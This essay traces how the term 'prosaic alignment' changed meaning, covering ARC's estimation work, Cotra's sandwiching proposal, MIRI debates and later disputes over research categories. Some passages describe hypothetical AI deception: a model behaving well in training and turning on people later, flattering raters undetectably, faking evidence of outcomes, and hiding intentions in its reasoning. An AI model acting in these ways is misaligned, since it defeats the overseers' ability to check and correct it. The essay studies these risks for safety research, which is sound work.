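A whole network is harder, because the outputs of one layer no longer follow a bell curve and tend to rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a summary of the outputs at each layer, which contains their averages and how they vary together. For greater accuracy, the summary also includes numbers that describe how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's summary from the previous one until it reaches the final output, without running the network on any inputs.

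Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to get a typical error of ε. Each input takes about n² operations in a network with n units per layer, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations, which is n times fewer. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, when n is large and the permitted error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the new method beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

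The advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an algorithm using about as many operations as N random samples would need could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100N to within 30 per cent. If N is a million, the event has a probability of one in 100 million, and a million random samples would have a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

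These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't found a way to update its estimates as the weights change. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements, acknowledged that the method breaks down even for random networks as the number of layers grows. The method is also often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to make it run fast on real hardware.

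The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually plans to monitor a model's training, estimate the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe, and train it to lower that estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out this plan and says that the group has recently spent very little time on what behaviour the model should be aligned to. The 2026 result is therefore progress on a mathematical problem, but still a long way from a method for aligning AGI.

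Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

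He also called ARC's approach the best single backup plan "if more prosaic methods break down". By his 2016 definition, ARC works on aligning prosaic AGI, because it studies the kind of network that AI companies already train. But in 2026 he used "prosaic" for the alignment methods that most other researchers use. ARC runs experiments, including some on small language models with one to four layers, mainly to check whether its estimates are accurate.

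### Machine learning without the prosaic hypothesis

MIRI started a machine learning research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in 2016, a few months before Christiano wrote about prosaic AGI. It addressed the case in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from the machine learning of the time. The agenda could be read as preparation for prosaic AGI, and someone later suggested that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had gone into it for that reason.

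A commentator who had written about the agenda for MIRI in 2016 disagreed, saying that none of MIRI's major programmes had focused on prosaic alignment. The agenda assumed that AGI might come from descendants of current techniques, that working with machine-learning ideas could improve understanding of alignment, or both. In the commentator's view, it also took for granted that people would need deep new insights into intelligence before they could align an AGI. It didn't assume that aligning prosaic AGI was feasible.

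This reply makes the feasibility claim part of the meaning of "prosaic alignment". Christiano had not done so, since he recommended the work to people who doubted that it would succeed. A descendant of current techniques could well be a prosaic AGI, unless someone had added a fundamentally new idea. So the agenda was closer to Christiano's subject than the commentator acknowledged. But the commentator was right that someone can work on machine learning without expecting AGI to be prosaic or existing ideas to be enough to align it. MIRI's researchers soon gave the agenda less attention, mostly because its problems didn't seem tractable enough.

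The agenda was also less concerned with present-day systems than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which expected practical work on modern systems to help with many different risks, near and distant. Accepting the construction hypothesis was separate from choosing to work experimentally. A researcher who was sure that AGI would need a new theory of intelligence could have run the paper's experiments, while Christiano could take prosaic AGI seriously and work mainly by inventing hypothetical scenarios, such as ones about hacked cameras.

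## How did the phrase come to mean experiments on language models?

In 2016 researchers had little to experiment on that resembled an AGI. AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go but couldn't do anything else. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt almost any task described in writing, and on many subjects it had been trained on far more text than its users had read. Researchers who had imagined systems with more knowledge than their supervisors now had a crude example to work with.

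### Cotra's proposal

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested that alignment researchers practise on what she called "narrowly superhuman" models. A model qualifies if it is, or could become, better than some group of people at a particular task. The group can be workers hired online for small jobs, so GPT-3 could qualify in medicine even if any doctor would do better. This was Cotra's own view, not that of Open Philanthropy, where she worked.

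Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could. But its makers had trained it to continue text, and if someone described an illness, it tended to write what a random internet user might write next. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 did could get the best health advice it was capable of giving, and how they would know when they had got it. The raters in Christiano's story about faked videos face the same difficulty, because they also have to judge a system that knows more than they do.

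Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, summarising or writing stories, for which nobody can write down a scoring rule. A superhuman Go program such as AlphaGo Zero was unsuitable because a computer can tell who won, so its designers never had to rely on human judgement. Researchers would take a large existing model and train it further with human feedback until it was useful. Building a bigger model, such as GPT-4, didn't count.

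She called one kind of project "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For example, expert programmers might first train a model to write short programs. People who can't program then try to train the model to the same standard without drawing on the experts' knowledge. They may divide the problem among many people, use other models to explain technical terms, or have the model justify its answers in simpler language. The researchers then compare the two results. If an AGI surpassed everyone, all of humanity would be in the non-programmers' position, with no experts to check the results. Sandwiching lets researchers practice for that situation while experts can still check them.

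OpenAI had already done something similar but easier. In 2020 a team led by Christiano trained a language model on human ratings to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than those the posters had written. When the team pushed the model too hard towards high predicted ratings, it produced repetitive or offensive summaries. They fixed this by penalising the model for straying too far from the way people write. But the raters could tell a good summary from a bad one, so the team didn't test what happens when raters can't.

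### Why practise on GPT-3?

Cotra argued mainly that people should practise what they eventually need to be good at. Human feedback depends largely on practical details, such as which judges to hire, how to train them and how to word the questions. More helpful models could also assist with alignment research in the years before AGI, and experiments could test theorists' ideas. Cotra thought it quite possible that no training method could meet Christiano's worst-case standard, but that researchers could still find one that works given how networks actually learn.

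The obvious worry is that an AI could understand it is in training, behave well for that reason, and turn on people once it is free to act. Cotra admitted that her projects weren't designed to find this treachery. She expected that milder forms would appear first, and that researchers with experience of large models could look for them. That is plausible if models start trying to deceive people while they are still bad at it, but there may be no mild form to study if a model only starts once it is likely to succeed. Cotra also argued that a good part of the danger comes from more mundane failures, which her projects were better suited to address.

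John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that sandwiching would be as tractable as it sounds. He compared it to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law, working with a lawyer who has the opposite problem. He argued that their contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert, even though people have had centuries to find a remedy. He expected the most impressive results to come from projects that avoided the hard part. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem and that nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard. Her reply is fair, but Wentworth's warning is a good reason to check whether the supervisors in any successful experiment could have spotted a bad answer anyway.

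Cotra identified the work by the kind of model and the kind of task, so a researcher could take it up without an opinion on the construction hypothesis. Her proposal does not contain the word "prosaic", and she did not argue that AGI would need no new ideas.

### The response from MIRI

Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on Cotra's draft in the first days of March. Cotra had written that most MIRI researchers probably considered such work very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky objected that this was unfair. He wrote that every year or two he asked Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, whether Olah had all the resources he could use, and that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on that research. Cotra replaced the sentence with one describing Yudkowsky's position as "cautious relative optimism" compared with other work outside MIRI, and Yudkowsky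 endorsed the new version.

He liked the medical example for a different reason from hers. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the model apply it. If an AGI with superhuman abilities were still that opaque, he wrote, everyone would die at once. He was therefore more hopeful about trying to find the knowledge inside the network than about finding better ways to influence the model's behavior from outside. Hubinger agreed, and thought making language models transparent was the most valuable direction in standard machine-learning research.

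In response, Cotra changed her central question. The draft had asked how people could use demonstrations and feedback to train GPT-3 to give its best advice, and the final version didn't specify a method. But she didn't want to make transparency the slogan. She associated it with tools that resemble neuroscience, which she doubted would work on a model whose concepts people don't share.

Yudkowsky considered sandwiching a separate and in some ways much more ambitious project, because it asks for better performance than the training data contain. He saw some value in it as a test of whether researchers can build a system that doesn't fool gullible people, with less gullible people available to check. The system must not yet be an AGI, he added, and must not anticipate the checkers. A system that knows experts will examine its work has a reason to be honest even if its training failed.

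They also discussed how to deal with deception. Yudkowsky thought that some knowledge of a system's thoughts would at least provide a few warnings, until the system became able to hide its thoughts. Hubinger again favoured using tools that reveal a model's thoughts during training, before the model learns to deceive them. Cotra worried that this would make the tools unreliable. Hubinger considered the risk manageable, because gradient descent is too simple a process to defeat a careful overseer, though a deceptive model might be able to.

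The most important disagreement was about how networks generalise. Cotra had described theorists as assuming the worst case, in which a network that could fit its training data in several ways always learns the one that is worst for people. Yudkowsky replied that this accurately described humanity's experience with machine learning. Cotra knew many researchers who would disagree, because they saw networks generalising in human-like ways. She didn't find their arguments especially compelling and remained unsure.

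Yudkowsky favoured some experiments on language models, but he thought humanity was very far from being able to align an AGI.

### An argument over whether prosaic alignment is "impossible"

By November 2021 people were using "prosaic alignment" in several senses within a single conversation. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, published that month, is a transcript of Yudkowsky taking questions from other researchers, some of them anonymous. He thought almost everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would be useless for a system far more capable than people. In his view, Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though they were all wrong, and Olah would do "far too little", too late.

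Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the discussion with what he called a rant. He complained that MIRI had kept to its own framing through years of progress in neural networks instead of adapting to prosaic alignment. He said that only Yudkowsky and a few core people at MIRI believed prosaic alignment was impossible, and that they had never given a good argument for it. He compared them to someone who sees a car accelerating towards them and decides that nothing could stop it. He added that some researchers who disagreed with them worked with neural networks and knew the details, so their opinions should count for more.

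Other participants pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't said "impossible". One took him to mean that success almost certainly wouldn't happen, because people are bad at things. Another distinguished "impossible" from "doomed", which also depends on how likely people are to solve the problem before somebody builds AGI. MIRI's researchers had made the same kind of forecast in 2016. But a forecast of failure needs reasons, and Shimi had a point when he asked for more detailed criticism of particular projects, because a researcher who hears only that the whole field is failing can't tell what to do differently.

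Another commenter thought that Shimi was conflating two debates, one about how hard the alignment problem is and the other about how powerful "prosaic alignment techniques" are. In this commenter's analogy, Yudkowsky wanted to cure ageing, and people kept offering him ways to treat cancer with radiotherapy. Shimi replied that people who study ageing use "quite prosaic techniques" themselves. Both used the adjective to describe techniques, but Shimi used it in its everyday sense of ordinary and practical.

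Shimi wondered whether the disagreement was only about how large the category was. His own version was large and included Christiano and Hubinger, who he thought were working on the core problems while basing much of their thinking on current machine learning. When Ben Pace asked him for a case that the work would succeed, he listed theoretical ideas as well as research on language models. He also described prosaic alignment researchers by where they could be found, mostly on the Alignment Forum, at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and at a few research groups. None of this depends on what a person believes about how AGI will be built.

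One participant, who was partly guessing at Yudkowsky's views, separated two possible claims more carefully. The participant agreed with the first, that people cannot align an AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, largely because current machine learning produces such opaque models. The second was that all alignment work involving experiments on neural networks is doomed, and the participant didn't think Yudkowsky believed that at all. On this account, Yudkowsky rejected the claim that people could align an AGI without such new ideas, but he did not reject the experimental style of research, which fits his comments to Cotra in March.

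Rob Bensinger of MIRI also denied that the institute had contempt for experimental work. Someone else replied that Shimi's impression was understandable, since most of what MIRI had published was decision theory and logic. Shimi later apologised for his tone and for reading Yudkowsky as accusing other researchers of knowingly faking their work.

A shorter exchange in the same thread was about what the phrase means. One commenter wrote that if superintelligence is roughly "GPT-17" with some reinforcement learning added, then understanding how algorithms on the scale of GPT-3 work is exceptionally important. The commenter also wrote that "prosaic alignment is the only kind of alignment" if superintelligence never happens.

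Another commenter didn't see why that would be true under the original definition. They wrote that Christiano's research was about aligning superintelligent systems and that "prosaic" had never meant "dumb". The first commenter answered that prosaic alignment can also apply to systems that aren't superintelligent.

That answer is correct, but it doesn't make the claim true, because other kinds of alignment can apply to weak systems too. Suppose somebody used a new theory of intelligence to build an assistant about as capable as an office worker. The assistant wouldn't be superintelligent, or prosaic on Christiano's definition, but its owners would still want it to do as they ask. The claim makes sense only if "prosaic alignment" means the alignment of ordinary, manageable AI. Still, the objection shows that some people had the 2016 definition in mind and noticed when others departed from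 it. A post dated 16 November that links to the discussion makes a case for how people "might succeed at prosaic AI alignment", so it also uses the phrase for a problem that somebody might solve.

### Nanda's step from a hypothesis to a method

A month later, *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) presented the hypothesis and the method together. It was for people who already knew why alignment might matter and wanted to know what its researchers worked on. Neel Nanda had recently joined Anthropic as a researcher, but he wrote the overview before starting there.

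He listed four beliefs he thought were behind the biggest disagreements about what to work on, and called one of them "Prosaic AI Alignment". He used the name for the possibility that people have already found all the key insights needed to build AGI, not for a kind of research. If they have, AGI will probably look like current systems, only better and more powerful, and researchers should concentrate on aligning the most powerful current systems and on other empirical work. If a fundamental insight is missing, they should put more effort into conceptual work, recruiting and training researchers, and projects that would be useful in many different futures.

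The definition from AISafety.info takes the same step. Set out in full, Nanda's argument needs four premises:

1. People have already found all the key insights that AGI requires.
2. If they have, AGI will be a more powerful version of current systems.
3. Failures and fixes seen in today's models carry over to much more capable ones.
4. Given all this, work on today's models is a better use of researchers' time than the alternatives.

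The first premise is a strong form of the construction hypothesis, which Nanda presents only as a possibility. The third is the *transfer premise*, which he doesn't state. Without it the argument fails, because two systems can be built in the same way and behave differently. Suppose a company's chatbot flatters its users. The company pays people to mark down flattering answers, and the flattery stops. Years later the company trains a far more capable model by the same method. That model might learn to flatter people in ways the raters don't notice, which would earn it better marks than not flattering them at all. If it did, the first two premises would still be true, but the company would have been wrong to conclude from an experiment on the old chatbot that the method would stop the new model's flattery.

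The fourth premise can also fail. According to Cotra, Christiano considered experiments like hers among the best alignment research that large numbers of people could do, but he thought conceptual work was a better use of his own time. A researcher can therefore accept the first three premises and still do conceptual work instead of experiments.

An argument for experiments doesn't need the first premise either, because an experiment's value depends on transfer. The commenter who separated the claims about doom also described a view on which AGI will require deep new insights but will still be similar enough to today's neural networks for researchers to learn something important from experiments on them. Someone with that view rejects the construction hypothesis but accepts at least part of the transfer premise. The construction hypothesis still matters because it makes transfer more likely,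 since AGI would probably have more in common with current systems if it were built like them.

### What supports the transfer premise, and what would break it?

Some of the support comes from scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Nanda noted that later models such as GPT-3 confirmed the laws' predictions. This regularity makes it reasonable to hope that large models resemble small ones in other ways. But scaling laws describe average prediction error. A model can get steadily better at predicting text while a particular ability, such as recognising that it is being tested, goes from useless to reliable over a fairly short stretch of that improvement.

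Another reason to expect transfer is that the supervisors' position stays much the same. If a method helps laypeople of differing ability match experts in several subjects, Cotra saw no particular reason for it to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This is a good argument about one short step, but getting to an AGI far beyond every expert may take many such steps, and a small loss at each could add up.

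Cotra suggested ways to check the method once models had surpassed the experts. For example, if a model picked stocks better than any analyst, researchers could have top analysts train one copy and ordinary people train another, giving both groups the best available assistance. If the assistance works, the trainers' expertise should hardly matter, and the two copies should behave alike. That result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a sufficiently clever model might mislead both groups in the same way.

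Researchers could also compare a model trained on the analysts' feedback with one trained on how the stocks performed over the following year. The stocks' performance is the correct answer, so nobody has to judge the second model's reasoning. But Cotra didn't want people to depend on outcomes in the long run, because a much more capable AI could fake the evidence of them, as in Christiano's story about the computing cluster.

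Yudkowsky's main reason for doubt is that researchers must train a system in settings where misbehaviour is harmless and then rely on it in settings where it isn't. If the system can tell these settings apart, good behaviour in the first is weak evidence about the second. In the November discussion he also mentioned that evolution selected humans for maximising their number of descendants, yet humans do a great deal else. Nanda used the same comparison to explain how a network can do well in training while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. Evolution favoured people who wanted food, status and pleasure because such people had more children. Once circumstances changed and birth control became available, the same desires no longer had that effect. Nanda's comparison is thus one of the better reasons to doubt the premise that his own argument for empirical work requires.

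The analogy with evolution illustrates how transfer could fail even if a system's design stays the same and only its abilities and surroundings change. It isn't conclusive, because AI developers can at least try to inspect a model's goals and correct them along the way, which evolution couldn't do with people's goals.

If a small model learns to mislead its raters and larger models do the same, the small model was also a useful warning, even if the fix that worked on it fails on them. Fixes are harder to carry over because they have to work against any new ways the larger model can go wrong. Someone could therefore reasonably trust experiments to reveal problems but not to confirm that a fix will work. Researchers had little direct evidence about fixes in 2021 and considerably more by 2026.

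### Why the name may have shifted

The meaning may have changed because a hypothesis stops being a useful label for people once nearly everyone around them accepts it, though none of these writers proposed this explanation. In 2016, saying that a researcher worked on aligning prosaic AGI distinguished them from the researchers at MIRI, who were hoping for AGI of another kind. But if nine out of ten safety researchers at a company expect AGI to be a descendant of GPT-3, that expectation does little to distinguish one from another. They still differ in whether they spend the day on proofs or on training runs, so the old name can come to mean working on training runs.

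The texts of 2021 fit this fairly well. Shimi identified prosaic alignment researchers largely by their employers, without mentioning a forecast. The commenter who cited the original definition was arguing about Yudkowsky, whom a participant in the discussion described as extremely sceptical that AGI would be just a scaled-up version of current systems. It makes sense that the older meaning would last longest where people still disagreed about the hypothesis.

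There was also much more experimental work for the phrase to describe. In reply to a reader, Nanda wrote that much of the safety research at AI companies was an attempt to align large language models, mostly with tools such as RLHF. Cotra had argued that this kind of research could grow much faster than theory. She thought that a good software engineer could retrain for it in 6 to 12 months, and that it could grow to perhaps 1 or 5 per cent of all work in machine learning. If most newcomers to the field learned "prosaic alignment" as a name for their colleagues' work, many would have had no reason to look up a blog post from 2016.

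Some evidence counts against this explanation. In December 2021, Nanda listed the hypothesis among the biggest sources of disagreement in the field, so researchers evidently still disagreed about it. The explanation fits this only if the disagreement was mostly between groups, such as MIRI and the companies, and not within them. None of these texts measures how many people in each group accepted the hypothesis. Shimi's claim that almost everybody disagreed with MIRI was about a different question, whether prosaic alignment was possible, and was only his impression of the researchers he knew.

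The ordinary meaning of "prosaic" may have been enough by itself to change what the phrase meant. Someone who has never heard of Christiano will naturally take "prosaic alignment" to mean the unglamorous, practical kind, and Shimi slipped into that sense while arguing with people who knew the original definition. The two explanations can both be true, since agreement about AGI would have made the original meaning less useful, and the word already had another meaning in everyday English.

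## What does the label cover now, and who disputes its limits?

By the end of 2024, researchers could argue about what counted as prosaic alignment without mentioning how anyone would build AGI. John Wentworth, who had doubted in 2021 that Cotra's sandwiching would be tractable, had one such argument with Leo Gao, another alignment researcher.

The dispute began on 26 December 2024, when Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compared his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He wrote that most AI safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. He took this as given and mostly tried to explain how it had happened.

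Wentworth's explanation uses two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows instead of what people expect to hear. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into another line of work. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. As this repeats, the field comes to consist mostly of people like Bob. Wentworth acknowledged that the easy problems could also be the right ones, so his story explains how a field could go wrong but isn't evidence that this one did.

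### Does interpretability count?

Gao introduced the word "prosaic" in the comments on Wentworth's post, which doesn't use it. Gao agreed that most prosaic alignment work was a search under the streetlight but denied that the whole field had gone wrong. The post reminded Gao of language and vision researchers who used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers. Those researchers had noticed real faults but were wrong to conclude that nobody was making progress on intelligence. Gao also guessed that at least 90 per cent of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, were useless for building AGI, and yet AI was advancing alarmingly fast.

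Wentworth replied that he worried less about the amount of bad work than about the bad work spreading most successfully. He also claimed that "prosaic alignment as a category" makes no progress on the hard problems, even indirectly. One of his tests was whether a piece of work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict.

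Gao's counterexample was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Gao thought it might work or might be a dead end, and pointed out that researchers had once been just as unsure whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that wrote amusing articles about unicorns, was a step towards AGI. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. But he didn't usually count it as prosaic alignment, because it was "quite different in terms of culture and mindset". Gao didn't want to argue about the label.

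Under Christiano's definition, interpretability research on language models clearly counts as prosaic alignment, as long as the researchers hope to use it on an AGI built the same way. These researchers and people who train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests may both expect AGI to be a very large neural network, so a forecast about AGI wouldn't separate the two groups. Wentworth separated them by how they do their work.

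Sorting research this way can make a criticism hard to refute. If a critic removes the promising work from a category because it is promising, the rest will look hopeless. Wentworth didn't quite do that, since he gave culture as his reason for excluding interpretability and left plenty in the category that he could have been wrong about. But he also said interpretability was much closer to his picture of a field that looks beyond the streetlight, so it's hard to separate his reason for excluding it from his good opinion of it.

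### Gao's four other areas

Gao then named four more areas of research that seemed plausibly good:

- *Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately give a suspected fault, such as a tendency to deceive, to find out how little it takes to produce it.
- *The science of generalisation* asks why networks carry what they have learned over to some new situations and not others.
- *Goodhart robustness* means building a scoring system that doesn't fail catastrophically when a model searches hard for outputs that score well.
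- *Scalable oversight* means helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Gao suggested testing it on human experts who have reasons to mislead their supervisors.

Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning an AGI significantly smarter than people, even indirectly, by aligning a weaker AI and having it do the remaining research. He said some versions might be useful, but that they didn't resemble any work he had heard of. He then remembered one exception, singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, though he thought most of its value was again for interpretability. He also conceded that demonstrations of frightening behaviour might help the political case for AI safety.

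One commenter couldn't see how scalable oversight could be useless to people who planned to hand alignment research over to AI, since they would need some way to check the results. This is a strong objection to Wentworth's claim about the indirect route. To answer it, he would have to examine the known methods of checking closely and show that each one fails.

Another commenter complained that critics rarely take that close look. This commenter shared Wentworth's worries and thought much prosaic work was doomed, but said that people with those worries kept repeating one general objection, often apparently without reading the papers. In the commenter's experience, researchers were often willing to discuss how their work might fail and even to change direction. The commenter gave Wentworth some credit for a detailed critique of AI control, which aims to get useful work out of an AI that may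 be working against its users. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect the critique to lead to any useful research, because the writing on control didn't seem to have a coherent model behind it that he could engage with. The commenter replied that control was a poor target, since the people who work on it openly say they aren't attempting the hard part.

Theorists also disagreed among themselves. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where people were working on the core problems. One of its organisers shared some of his concerns but found blanket dismissals silly, and called research on debate and delegated oversight vitally important.

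A later reviewer thought the post mostly expressed Wentworth's taste for "physics-type approaches to alignment rather than prosaic ones". The reviewer was contrasting prosaic research with research that resembles physics, whereas in 2016 the alternative to prosaic AGI was an AGI based on some new idea about intelligence. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems that people can solve.

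Some of the disagreement goes beyond taste, though. Wentworth's test is whether the work will still matter after unpredictable changes, which is a demanding form of the transfer premise. None of the replies shows that Gao's four areas would pass this test, and Gao claimed only that they might be worthwhile.

### Other boundaries

Four days after Wentworth's post, Tan (2024) used "prosaic" to distinguish between two kinds of interpretability research in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing how its parts work. Tan was leaving it for "more empirical ('prosaic') interpretability / safety work" because Tan was more interested in a model's goals and beliefs than in how it stores a particular fact. Tan admired, for example, research on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that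 A is B may be unable to say what B is. Researchers can discover this by asking the model questions, without looking inside the network.

Tan and Wentworth may agree. If Wentworth meant mechanistic interpretability when he praised the culture of interpretability, both exclude the study of inner mechanisms from the prosaic category and could include the study of behaviour. But some of Tan's readers doubted that experiments on questions and answers were interpretability. Tan conceded that the work wasn't really about a model's internals, but kept the name because the aims were similar. Another reader thought "prosaic" had the right associations only for people who had already heard of prosaic alignment, which the reader called "a pretty bad name", and proposed "AI cognitive psychology" instead.

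*Structural proxies* draws the boundary differently again, grouping research by how it copes with the lack of a superhuman AI to study. Researchers use prosaic techniques "like RLHF and interpretability" to make current models safer, in the hope that the results will generalise. Model organisms, control and agent foundations (theoretical work on how powerful AI systems will reason) are separate groups. Wentworth, by contrast, excluded interpretability from the prosaic category and dismissed model organisms along with the rest of it. *Structural proxies* acknowledges in a footnote that its groups overlap, since researchers use prosaic techniques to make model organisms.

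One reason to keep model organisms separate is that their faults are artificial. In another discussion, a researcher used "prosaic" to describe the problem being studied, contrasting model organisms with "prosaic problems", which current models have without anyone planting them. The researcher's example was a trick for extracting information by writing the first few words of a model's answer and letting the model continue. The trick may work on today's models only because they haven't been trained to expect it, so the researcher thought it more informative to try it on a model that had been deliberately trained to do so.

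"Prosaic" can also describe a family of training methods, as in *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*. These methods score a model's outputs and adjust its weights to make the better outputs more likely. The post argues that they could align even an AI much smarter than people, if its makers use them in the right way.

The usual objection is that an AI can give good answers in training for many reasons, so rewarding the answers doesn't determine its motives. The author replies that training strengthens whatever process produced the answer. Suppose a model writes a kind reply to someone who has just lost a job. If its trainers first got it to play a very kind person, rewarding the reply may strengthen something inside the model that represents kindness. If a cleverer model writes the same reply because it has worked out what the trainers want, the reward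 strengthens that calculation instead. The author therefore wants to start with a model too simple to reason about its training and make it more intelligent only later, for example by training it on mathematics. If all goes well, the model will then solve the problems because it wants to help, and each reward will strengthen that wish.

A commenter objected that the training might strengthen only an imitation of kindness, such as a habit of writing things that users rate as kind. The two could look the same in training but lead to very different actions once the AI became far more powerful. The author accepted this danger and recommended aiming for corrigibility, a willingness to accept human correction. The author thought even an imperfectly corrigible AI would hold back from the drastic actions that make small errors disastrous. The commenter expected corrigibility to have imitations too,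 and wasn't persuaded that imperfect versions would be safe. This part of the disagreement depends on what training strengthens inside a model, and neither had experiments to show that.

Classifying work by its techniques gives different results from classifying it by how the research is done. The post reasons about a hypothetical AI without running experiments, so it counts as prosaic alignment if the label means using RLHF and similar methods, but not if it means doing experimental work. The definition based on techniques also doesn't require the hypothesis about how AGI will be built, because someone could build an AGI on a new theory of intelligence and still train it with human ratings.

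### The original meaning in recent texts

AISafety.info's entry on prosaic alignment still combines the hypothesis about how AGI will be built with the experimental style of research. Its examples are debate, imitating humans, preference learning, and iterated distillation and amplification. In the last of these, proposed by Christiano, a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person working with the model's help.

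Debate and Christiano's proposal both began largely as theoretical arguments. According to *What just happened?*, a history of the field by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, Christiano's main idea was that if an AI that imitates a human is safe, people can combine many of these AIs into a more capable system that is still safe. In this account, he and the researchers behind similar proposals, including debate, went on to do engineering work on RLHF that had little to do with the theory.

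The entry's examples therefore fit its hypothesis better than they fit its description of the research as "often relatively concrete and empirical", though "often" allows for exceptions. In a later discussion about what to call today's AI, someone cited the entry to show that the phrase should be read as "(prosaic AI) alignment", but the entry's sentence about experiments could support the other reading.

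Some older popular accounts also treated prosaic alignment as both a forecast and a school of research. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an article for general readers, called it the most popular paradigm in the field but defined it by the expectation that people will train superintelligent AI in the same way as today's models. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler compared alignment to a scene in the animated film *The Wrong Trousers*, in which a dog on a toy train lays track just in time to keep the train from crashing. He complained that prosaic alignment was concerned only with the first piece of track. This makes most sense as a complaint about the hypothesis, since later AI systems may be nothing like the first dangerous ones.

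*What just happened?* separates the meanings more carefully. Its author quotes Christiano's 2016 definition of prosaic AGI but calls the movement that followed "pragmatic alignment", meaning people who justified their work by its expected benefits for safety and almost never challenged others who misused such arguments. The author's own hope is to use agent foundations to align "otherwise-prosaic" AGIs made from neural networks. Someone with this plan accepts the construction hypothesis but still looks for a deeper theory of intelligence, which is unnecessary according to the feasibility claim.

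The author thinks that Christiano implicitly ruled this plan out by treating prosaic alignment as the opposite of understanding intelligence. Christiano's definition doesn't rule it out, because it restricts only the ideas used to build an AGI. Researchers could still use an entirely new theory of agents to align an AGI built with familiar techniques. The author's reading is understandable, though, because Christiano was arguing against people who thought that a deeper understanding had to come first.

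### Related criticisms of the word "alignment"

Other critics focus on what experiments on current models can show, more than on the word "prosaic". Jha and colleagues recommend separating an alignment ideal, such as preventing AI systems from taking over, from the proxy researchers study instead. No generally superhuman AI exists to align, so researchers concerned about takeover often examine the apparent preferences of existing models. Jha and colleagues suggest calling this proxy "preference alignment". A system is aligned in this sense if it has something like preferences and they are desirable by some standard.

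Suppose researchers train a model until it stops choosing to lie in a set of invented dilemmas. One critic may doubt that the choices reveal any preference at all. Another may accept that they do but doubt that a much more capable model would have the same preferences. If the researchers announce only that the model is "more aligned", listeners can't easily tell these criticisms apart. If they give the proxy they measured its own name, people can discuss whether the experiment measured it properly before asking whether it has anything to do with AI takeover.

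A model can also improve on a proxy while moving further from the ideal. For example, Jha and colleagues say that training a model to keep undesirable content out of its written reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. They accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once, but they don't think anyone has shown that conflicts are rare. They propose measuring one possible conflict by checking how often methods that reduce false statements also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive people.

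In 2026 another critic judged the same gap more harshly and called it "the projection problem". It arises when researchers turn a plan designed for superintelligent AI into tests of current language models. One result is that they confuse a failure to align a model with a model that has goals of its own. For example, researchers give a model two conflicting objectives, it acts on one of them, and they report signs of deception or self-interest. The critic thinks such tests show only that models can reason through a scenario and that their training is fragile. The critic points out that models also write about universal oneness when the conversation leads there, and nobody takes this as evidence that future AI will be deeply spiritual.

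The comparison is too hasty, because text about oneness does no harm, whereas a model that reasons its way to deception can act on it if it has access to someone's email. Knowing whether the model had a lasting goal helps predict what it will do next, but the deception can harm the email's owner either way. The critic also relied on the claim that current models are too inconsistent to carry out long deceptive plans, which becomes weaker as models improve.

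The critic's other complaint applies regardless of how capable models are. Tests and monitoring that began as research on human extinction can turn into ordinary product safety, which AI companies have a commercial reason to fund. Charitable money intended for neglected problems may then pay for work that would have happened without it. The critic compares this to charities that worry about rogue self-driving cars and pay to make current cars safer, which is valuable but also leads people to adopt the cars sooner.

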